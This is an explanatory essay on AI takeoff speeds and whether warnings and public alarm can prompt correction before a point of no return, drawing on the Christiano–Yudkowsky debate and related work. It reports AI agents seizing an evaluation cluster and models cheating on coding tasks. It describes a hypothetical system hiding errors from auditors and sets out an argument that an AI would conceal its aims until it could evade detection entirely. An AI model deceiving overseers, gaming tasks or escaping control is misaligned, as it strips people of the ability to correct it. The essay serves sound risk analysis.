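# Fast and gradual AI takeoff, and whether public alarm can come in time to correct course

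## The two arguments in outline

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last and whether ability will increase in small steps or one large one. If dangerous abilities arrive step by step, people may see trouble in weaker systems, become alarmed, and force changes before any system can do irreversible harm. If the abilities arrive all at once, people may see no clear evidence of danger until a disaster happens.

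### The terms

Developers train modern AI systems largely by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems until the scores rise. A system can score well without doing what its developers intended, for instance by faking the result of a hard task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the safety researcher, Patel (2026) describes the goal as a system that does what people ask in the way they mean it.

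Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The stage before it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Alignment matters more as ability grows. People can switch off or retrain a weak system that pursues the wrong aim. But Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Patel that humans would have very little chance of controlling systems much better than themselves at almost everything.

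In a gradual takeoff, each new level of capability comes after slightly weaker systems that already have large effects on the world. Many writers misleadingly call this "slow" takeoff. Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, stressed in an interview that it need not be slow in calendar time (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). A fast takeoff is too short or too abrupt for institutions to respond while it is under way. A takeoff can be both gradual and fast if, for example, it passes through every intermediate level in four months, which is too little time for most parliaments to respond.

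Writers use terms for warnings more loosely, and three need to be distinguished. A warning sign is any observed evidence of dangerous AI behaviour, whether or not anyone reacts to it. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives several examples, including Anthropic's Claude models cheating on coding problems.

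A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. The podcast notes of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, apply the term to the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* defines the term much more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a worse one by raising concern.

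A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to act because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. The comparison with AI comes from Yudkowsky's essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). People who stay seated when smoke comes under a door will leave when an alarm rings, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire, because they no longer fear looking foolish. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be such a signal for AI, but only if people had widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. There has never been such agreement about any milestone.

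### The optimistic argument

The hopeful case has five premises:

1. Takeoff is gradual.
2. Weaker systems show the danger first, in failures that people survive.
3. People recognise what they see.
4. Recognition becomes public alarm, and alarm becomes corrective action.
5. The correction arrives before the point of no return.

Public alarm here means concern that is widespread and ranks high enough among people's priorities to affect politics. Concern among a few specialists does not qualify, nor does a majority that reports unease in polls but votes on other issues. Corrective action means any change that lowers the danger, such as a technical fix, more safety research, a binding rule, or slower development.

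The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, even if it has not yet happened. The idea comes from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he imagines a superhuman system that its makers still keep confined. Nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. AI might still need years to take control of the world, but people can no longer prevent it. The chance to correct course can therefore end well before anything looks like a disaster.

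A hypothetical case shows how the premises fit together. Suppose an AI system runs purchasing for a chain of hospitals and starts hiding its mistakes from the auditors. The hospitals rely on it although it is far from superhuman, as one would expect in a gradual takeoff. It hides its mistakes badly, so an auditor catches it before any patient is harmed. Investigators conclude that the system deceived its supervisors. The press covers the story for months, voters care, and the legislature requires developers to demonstrate that their systems report honestly before release. The law is in force and working two years before anyone builds a system that could deceive every auditor.

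The same story can go wrong at any point. Developers might go straight from a clumsy system to a highly skilled one, without an intermediate version that hospitals could buy. The purchasing system might be honest, and deception might appear only in its far more capable successor. Investigators might classify the case as a software bug. Voters might be furious for only two weeks. Or everything might happen as described, but the law might come two years too late.

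Shah, Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson have all taken the gradualist side, though none of them argued from exactly these five steps. Bergal, who interviewed all three with colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, found that relative optimism often rested on expecting AI to develop gradually and people to fix problems as they found them. That version of the argument doesn't need public alarm if developers notice faults and repair them properly on their own initiative. Public alarm becomes essential when a repair is expensive, or when a company that stops to make it would fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

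People already rely on the argument. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, many people are waiting for more evidence before they accept the case for halting work on more capable general AI, partly because the harms from today's systems look so unlike the ones the case is about. Waiting is reasonable if better evidence will come while there is still time to use it. The five premises set out what this condition involves.

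### The counterargument

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of the opposing view. They argue that AI capability will jump, and that developers will then be using alignment methods on a strong system for the first time, having tested them only on weak ones. If the methods fail, the failure is irreversible because the system can prevent people from correcting it, so people get only one attempt.

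The critical attempt is the first use of alignment methods on a system able to cause irreversible harm if those methods fail. Ordinary engineering has no close equivalent. If a bridge collapses, its builder can study the wreckage and build a second one, and later builders can read the report, but after a failed critical attempt nobody would be in a position to use the lesson.

The jump matters to the argument because it removes the intermediate systems on which developers could have practised. Without it, the argument is weaker but does not fail, since even gradual progress includes a first system capable of irreversible harm. Much of the dispute is about how much practice on the system just below that one would help.

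Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) compares the plans that follow from the two views. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff has to have the theory of alignment ready in advance, because there will be no trial and error on the real system. Someone who expects a gradual one can worry less about settling every technical detail beforehand and should work more on the capacity to steer governments and companies as the technology arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares also want political preparation to start now. They advise against waiting for a disaster to alarm the public, since a clear one may never come and may not have the hoped-for effect.

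### How the premises combine

The optimistic argument is a conjunction, which means that its conclusion follows only if all five premises are true together. One false premise is enough to break it. A conjunction can therefore be much less likely than any of its parts. Suppose someone finds every premise quite plausible and gives each a probability of 0.8. The figure is only an illustration. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is

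0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. For the whole argument to reach even odds, each premise would need a probability of about 0.87. For the whole to be as likely as 0.8, each would need about 0.96.

Sums of this kind are easy to abuse. Someone could split the premise about alarm and action into two, give each half 0.8, and bring the total down to 0.26 without having learned anything about the world. The two halves ought to multiply back to whatever figure the undivided premise had. It also matters what each 0.8 refers to. The safe procedure is to judge each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones have already come true. Writing P(2 | 1) for the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, the rule is

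P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

and it holds whether or not the premises are independent.

The five premises are not independent, because the pace of takeoff affects nearly everything after it. In a fast takeoff there are few weaker systems to reveal the danger, little time to work out what a strange incident means, and even less time for alarm to turn into law. Suppose that each premise keeps its overall probability of 0.8, but that the last four each have a probability of 0.9 if takeoff is gradual and 0.4 if it is not (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8). Suppose too that those four are independent of one another once the kind of takeoff is known. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52.

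Multiplying the premises' probabilities can give too low a figure, and in this example it does so by a wide margin. With five premises at 0.8 each, the true probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 0, if no two premises ever fail together, to 0.8, if they always fail together. Because the premises depend on one another, strong evidence of a coming jump would refute the first and also weaken the rest. In the example, the chance that the other four all hold would drop from about 66% to under 3%.

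Denying a gradual takeoff weakens the optimistic argument much more than granting one strengthens it. Even if a gradual takeoff were certain, the example would leave roughly a one in three chance that a later step fails. Bergal, describing the disagreement with MIRI, had the impression that researchers there expected human-level AI to arrive quickly and possibly discontinuously, and that they also expected developers who hit a problem to patch over it and redeploy. Someone could drop the first belief and keep the second, and the optimistic argument would still fail at the step where recognizing a problem is supposed to lead people to correct it.

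A gradual takeoff may even make some later steps harder. Alexander notes that it would proceed through the usual political and economic competition, with many chances to influence events and nobody in control of them. An alarmed public would then have to sway many rival companies and governments, whereas in a sudden takeoff there might be only one project.

Christiano's own position in late 2026 illustrates how far the first premise is from the last. He is the gradualist in Alexander's account, although even then he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. In November 2026 he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in lectures the same month he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability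 in a few months. He said developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the infrastructure to slow down later. These views are hard to reconcile with much confidence that correction will come in time by itself.

Catastrophe does not necessarily follow if the optimistic argument fails. The first superintelligence might be well aligned even if alarm never comes. Shah has never relied on early warnings alone. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he also suggested that AI systems would probably become easier to understand as they grew more powerful. The counterargument also depends on several claims all being true, and it concludes that people get one attempt. Predicting disaster requires the further premise that this attempt fails.

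## What fast and gradual takeoff mean, and the case for each

The optimistic argument assumes that takeoff will be gradual, but people who accept or reject that assumption often mean different things by it. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists fast and slow takeoff among the concepts he would like AI safety researchers to rely on less, because he finds them very unclear. This is partly because some people measure the speed of takeoff by how much calendar time AI progress takes, while others measure it by changes in the economy.

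### Takeoff measured by the clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), which classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to go from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As summarised in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slow takeoff would give people time to found new institutions, while in a fast one they could use only what they had already prepared.

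*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out Bostrom's simple model of the process:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. If recalcitrance stays fixed and people supply a constant effort, intelligence rises in a straight line. If the system itself supplies most of the effort, that effort grows with its intelligence, and growth becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again. The equation therefore can't predict the speed of takeoff without an estimate of how quickly the remaining problems get harder compared with how quickly the system gets better at solving them.

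Both ends of Bostrom's measurement are also vague. An AI system can surpass every mathematician and still be worse than an ordinary manager at running a shop, so nobody can say exactly when it reached human level. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring changes in the physical world instead. She imagines that AI automates all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Her measure is how many years' worth of progress these fields would then make in each calendar year, relative to their average pace of discovery under humans over the last 20 years. Most people would barely call a rate of two a takeoff, while a rate of a hundred would bring a century of technology in a year.

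Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Forecasts for AI's capabilities and for its effects can indeed be decades apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labour only by 2116. They also found that better definitions would not resolve every disagreement, because people with the same training and data still reach very different conclusions.

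### Takeoff measured by world output

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines takeoff speed by growth in world output, so it doesn't need a definition of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Similarly, in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

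World output currently grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. World output has not doubled in four years in modern times, so even a slow takeoff would be very strange to live through.

A gradual takeoff may also give less warning than its name suggests. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows this example, with human output held at 1 for simplicity.

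| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Total output very nearly doubles in the four years before it, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet AI goes from producing about a tenth as much as people do in year 2 to three times as much in year 5. Most of the four-year doubling happens in its last two years.

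A small change in the assumptions reverses the classification, though someone living through the two versions might not notice much difference. If AI output grew fourfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced half as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Christiano set his threshold for a fast takeoff at a level he thought economic growth had never crossed. AI Impacts checked this against estimates of world output going back to prehistory, looking for any period in which output doubled without having previously doubled within a period four times as long. They found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Another probable case fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning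 of agriculture. These cases are weak evidence because the figures for prehistory are sparse, but it would be wrong to call the growth pattern in Christiano's definition unprecedented.

### Duration, continuity and concentration

When people call a takeoff "fast", they often conflate three properties. Duration is how long the takeoff lasts. Continuity is whether ability rises through many small steps or skips the levels in between. Concentration is whether one project gets far ahead of the others. None of these properties implies another, so a short takeoff need not be abrupt or leave a single winner, though people often assume it must.

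A process can be continuous and still very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the points a millimetre away.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and others published in 2025, AI matches the best human programmers early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Progress is continuous, because each system does AI research somewhat better than the last and helps to build the next. Under Bostrom's scheme, this is a moderate takeoff because it lasts months. Under Christiano's test, it would be fast if the economy doubled within a single year soon afterwards, because there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. As for concentration, one American company leads and a Chinese rival follows a few months behind.

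A lead of a few months matters more when technology is advancing faster. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* is about "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage in technology and other resources large enough for one group to take over the world. He describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A six-month lead would then be worth between 5 and 50 years of industrial progress, so a single group might come to dominate even without an abrupt takeoff. But the leader would have to stay six months ahead, and rivals could close the gap by copying its methods. Kokotajlo concluded that a key argument in his original essay had an important flaw, and he revised it.

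The optimistic argument depends on both the continuity and the duration of takeoff. In a continuous takeoff, people might see the danger in weaker systems first, but they also need time to do something about it. The one-year scenario is continuous but leaves little time to act.

### Why output may be the wrong thing to watch

Kokotajlo rejects Christiano's measure for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people should focus on the point of no return, which may well come before world output accelerates.

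Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, but they might require different abilities and follow after different delays. For growth to speed up, firms would need some years to build factories and get permits. A point of no return could come sooner or later than that. An AI system might become good at politics before it became good at construction. It might be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers but still affordable as the secret adviser to one political faction. To bring about a point of no return, it might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures were adequate, which could be much quicker than rebuilding the world's industry.

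The mismatch can occur in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people see plenty of warnings and powerful AI arrives step by step, but new technology takes years to spread. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period near 30%, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. In another, a government commandeers the country's computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The system soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy much. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff would be slow by the same test, although people lost control near the start.

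Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and controlled the main sea routes, and he thinks it was already too late for other societies to reverse this. Growth in world output became conspicuous only afterwards. Critics in the comments disputed whether growth looked so ordinary at the time. In one critic's modern version of the story, American output doubles in 15 years and again in 7 before an observer concedes that growth may have entered a new phase. In that version, the output figures contained a warning that the observer was slow to recognize. The example makes it unsafe to assume that output will accelerate before power shifts, though it doesn't establish that output always lags behind.

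Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions just before the first likely point of no return, including smaller failures to learn from, widespread awareness of the risk, and several competing projects instead of one. This definition focuses on the things that matter, but it makes noticed warnings part of what "slow takeoff" means, so we can't then ask whether a slow takeoff produces warnings. We can still ask that if we track AI ability, economic effects and warnings separately.

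### The debate of 2008

The dispute goes back to blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors hearing a pitch from an invented company called UberTool. UberTool plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, to keep the improvements to itself, and to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked why anyone would believe this about a small AI team but not about UberTool.

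Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Then he lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without dominating anything. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that leaked information helps competitors keep up. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the minds using them. He thought the better precedents were the appearance of animal brains and human brains.

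According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected takeoff to take decades or longer, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of scanned human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, so the debate moved to Christiano's version of gradualism.

### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

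Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier system will have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power. If he is right on both points, each stage of the takeoff follows a stage almost as dramatic, and the world never goes from normal to unrecognisable all at once.

Common sense and history support the first step. People usually build a poor version of a thing before a good one, and ships, computers and chess programs all improved fairly smoothly. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

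The second step relies on financial incentives. Suppose investors would pay some sum to train a system able to take over the world. Christiano argues that paying half as much six months earlier for a system that could transform the world but not take it over would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because its owners would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Competition for those profits would therefore lead developers to build systems with intermediate capabilities first.

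He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. In the long exchange of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he grants that AI will speed up AI research and that the process will run away. But a system that could transform itself in a day would come years after one that could do so in a month, and the earlier system would already have started the process. He describes a research field that doubles its pace in a year, then in six months, then in three. The intervals form a series:

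12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Every step in the series is the same size, and only the time between steps shrinks. The pace could double once in the first year, and then all the remaining doublings could happen in the second. In practice, some bottleneck would stop the series long before the end. As the example shows, Christiano can defend continuity and still expect an extremely eventful couple of years.

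He also argues that gradual takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, and he objects to seeing it as the uneventful scenario. For any given difficulty of building superintelligence, if the systems on the way there are useful, they earn money, attract investment and speed up research, so superintelligence arrives earlier than it would if they were useless. The world is also much stranger by the time it arrives.

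Yudkowsky thought this way of putting it was unfair. Christiano measures "sooner" back from the arrival of superintelligence, but the two sides also disagree about when that will be. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough may expect it next year, whereas the gradualist may expect a decade of increasingly powerful systems first. In that case, the gradualist expects the big effects later, counting from the present. Both descriptions are correct on their own terms. Christiano's compares the two kinds of takeoff at a fixed level of difficulty, while Yudkowsky's compares the beliefs that people on each side tend to hold.

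### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system will come first in some sense, but he argues that it can contain 95% of its successor's technology and have almost none of its effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none that flew almost as well.

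Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Systems below it need constant human effort, while those above it don't. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons for each old one. The threshold is a factor of 1. At 0.999, the neutron population shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its original size. Raising the factor by 0.2% therefore makes the final population nearly 500 million times larger.

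The mathematics is also consistent with Christiano's answer that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. At a factor of 1.001, the neutron population still needs about 700 generations to double. That is quick in a reactor because a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. A generation of AI might be a round of designing, training and testing a model, which takes weeks or months. Crossing the threshold guarantees eventual runaway growth, but how soon it comes depends on how long each round takes and how much it improves the AI. Yudkowsky guessed that the mediocre stage might last a month, or possibly an hour, but neither figure follows from the analogy.

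Another of his replies concerns thresholds outside the system. An AI system that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing would expect to get caught, so it would behave. A later version that is certain it can hide everything would no longer have that reason to wait. A gradual improvement in its ability to hide would then lead to a sudden change in its behaviour. This possibility is awkward for gradualists because it requires no jump in the technology.

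Yudkowsky also denies that useful AI would quickly raise world output. In 2021 he pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that nearly all the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would gain little. He could imagine a company developing technology good enough for a true self-driving car, and that technology ending the world a few years before the car was due to be approved. On this view growth stays near its trend until the catastrophe, so nobody sees a year of extraordinary growth beforehand. Christiano replied that factories, robots, solar panels and data centres leave plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them.

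The two also disagreed about surprises from small teams. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, broke sharply with earlier progress in computer Go. Yudkowsky saw it as typical of technology, in which the decisive prototype often appears outside the area where most of the money is going. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. Once AI became an enormous industry, he argued, the easy improvements would be gone and nobody could get so far ahead. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the industry went from spending $100 billion on research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

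This argument is strongest for improvements that everyone is already looking for. Many laboratories are competing to make models larger and cheaper, so none gets far ahead by doing so. Competition does much less to stop one laboratory from getting far ahead with an idea that most of the others think is worthless.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example was human evolution. According to Alexander, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the animals' place in the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. AI developers might likewise enlarge their systems many times with modest results, then enlarge them once more and get something that can take over the world.

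Seven million years separate humans from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees, a short part of evolutionary history even if the change seems gradual. Alexander compares this period with the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, and it is hard to see why engineering should progress on the same relative timescale as evolution.

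Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for producing technology, so it would not be surprising if a simple change would have made them far better at science. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap overnight when it finally does. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning. If a simple change would make a model ten times more useful, they will look for it immediately and sell a crude version of the result.

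Yudkowsky agreed that developers are aiming at generality in a way that evolution was not, so the curve could look different, and that the first general AI might be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he thought Christiano had explained away the one clear case without offering another. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so a fairly small genetic change must separate humans from animals like chimpanzees. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same kind of brain could later work out how to build a nuclear plant. So designs exist in which a small change brings a very wide range of abilities at once. Once AI developers found one, they could run it on a hundred times as much hardware, which evolution could not do with a brain.

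A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates the issue into two questions, whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their systems. Christiano's argument depends on the answer to both being yes. If no simple change was available to the chimpanzees, then the leap to humans reflects something about intelligence itself, rather than the fact that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. If developers leave simple changes undiscovered, they may find one when their systems are already strong.

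The answer to the first question is probably yes, given how few generations evolution had to work with. So the second question matters more, and on that Christiano has shown only that developers will want such changes. Wanting them is enough if the change means doing more of something familiar, but not if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Human evolution proves that abilities can widen suddenly, but it doesn't show how likely that is in a different process with different aims. Alexander was persuaded that the example should not count for much, which seems right.

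### How confident each side was

In 2021 and 2022, Christiano put the probability of fast takeoff, as defined by his own doubling test, at about one third. He gave only 10 to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky stated no probability for fast takeoff in the 2021 exchange, but he regarded the absence of an earlier four-year doubling as "massively overdetermined", meaning that several independent reasons each led to it.

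Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to bet. Christiano predicted that income from AI coding tools would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not forecast a particular path, though he was open to betting against Christiano's. He expected strange events near the end and had few firm expectations about the years before it. Christiano complained that someone in that position should not claim credit when developments surprised other people.

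They did settle on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached that standard on the 2025 problems, under the same time limits as the human contestants and without internet access. Yudkowsky was closer, but this should count only a little in his favour. He had thought the outcome about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should shift a neutral observer's odds between the two forecasters by a factor of about two. It is also only loosely connected with whether takeoff will be fast or gradual, because AI can reach a milestone sooner than people expected by improving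 steadily at a higher rate.

Christiano has since become less confident in slow takeoff. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, who had spoken to him a few days earlier, reports that he now gives it only a 40% chance by his own definition. The same commenter still rates Christiano's predictions somewhat above Yudkowsky's. These statements are compatible because, if superintelligence is close, there is too little time for a four-year doubling even if the technology improves smoothly. In 2021 Christiano had already said that his prediction would be wrong if truly drastic change came as soon as 2025.

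### The prediction of a transformed world

In his 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that extremely powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and everyone was probably alarmed. As of December 2026, the prediction has partly come true for AI's capabilities but not for the economy.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they link to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution as evidence. But they think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and they suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing at that rate takes 14 to 18 years to double.

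*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) allows for much faster change. It models three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and annual growth reaches 15%. At that rate, output would take about five years to double, which is still slower than the stage Christiano expected to come first.

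If the first one-year doubling of world output starts this decade, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's test, and his economic prediction would fail. Suppose the doubling began at the end of 2028. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. If it grew by about 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years, which almost nobody expects. If superintelligence is still ten or fifteen years away, the intermediate stage could still happen.

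Yudkowsky's forecast that economic output would stay close to its trend has held so far. But it would also have held if AI were simply spreading slowly through the economy, as Moll and Imas believe, with no catastrophe at the end. His claims about technology have been less accurate. Powerful AI came through a long series of models that people paid for, in the part of the industry where most of the money was going, much as Christiano expected, rather than as a prototype with no useful predecessors. Yudkowsky had said that his view allowed for this, and he had mentioned much better coding assistants as something people might see within ten years. But he denied that people could learn much from such systems about the stage after them.

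The smooth curve up to December 2026 can't show whether progress will stay smooth, because it would look the same just below a threshold. The best place to look for a change of pace is probably inside the AI companies. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and note that the companies are best placed to track it. The public mainly sees the products and the economy. If AI ability keeps rising step by step while economic growth stays near 3%, experts could have the succession of weaker systems that the optimistic argument requires, but most voters could still see an ordinary economy.

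## How long a takeoff might last

How long a takeoff lasts depends mostly on how much AI speeds up its own improvement. If every advance makes the next one come sooner, AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a year or two. If good ideas run out faster than AI gets better at finding them, the same change could take decades. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published measurements directly relevant to this question, though much of the best evidence is still secret.

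### The research feedback loop

AI improves mainly because companies use more computing power and researchers find better software. Software here means the model designs, training methods and data that turn computing power into ability. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can adopt a new training method as soon as it has tested it. Arguments for a very short takeoff are therefore mostly about software.

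In the research feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A company's current system proposes experiments, writes the code for them and analyses the results. When an experiment finds a better method, the company uses it to train a more capable system on the same chips, or to run more copies of a system as good as the old one. Either way, the company has more research labour, so the next improvement should take less time.

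But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each improvement usually takes more work than the last. This is the recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) measure its effect with a single number, r. It is how many times software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort put into it to date doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it gets the same results from half the computing power.

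### When progress speeds up

Let A be the level of software and C the cumulative research effort. In suitable units, the definition of r gives

A = C^r

Suppose that AI does all the research and the company's hardware never changes. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month is proportional to A:

dC/dt = k × A

For A to double, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. But A is also twice as high as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so research goes twice as fast. The length of each doubling, as a multiple of the last, is

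2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer. The table uses a first doubling of four months, chosen only for illustration. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling as a multiple of the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 |
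| First doubling (months) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth doubling (months) | 13 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Tenth doubling (months) | 58 | 4 | 0.5 |
| All ten doublings (months) | 214 | 40 | 17.5 |

With r = 0.7, a thousandfold improvement takes almost 18 years. With r = 1.5 it takes less than a year and a half, and the whole infinite series of doublings adds up to a finite time:

4 ÷ (1 − 0.794) ≈ 19 months

The series cannot continue indefinitely, because software would become infinitely efficient after 19 months. More believable is the early part, in which software improves about sixteenfold in the first 12 months and then another 64-fold in the next six. Someone who judged the pace by the first year would badly underestimate the progress in the following six months.

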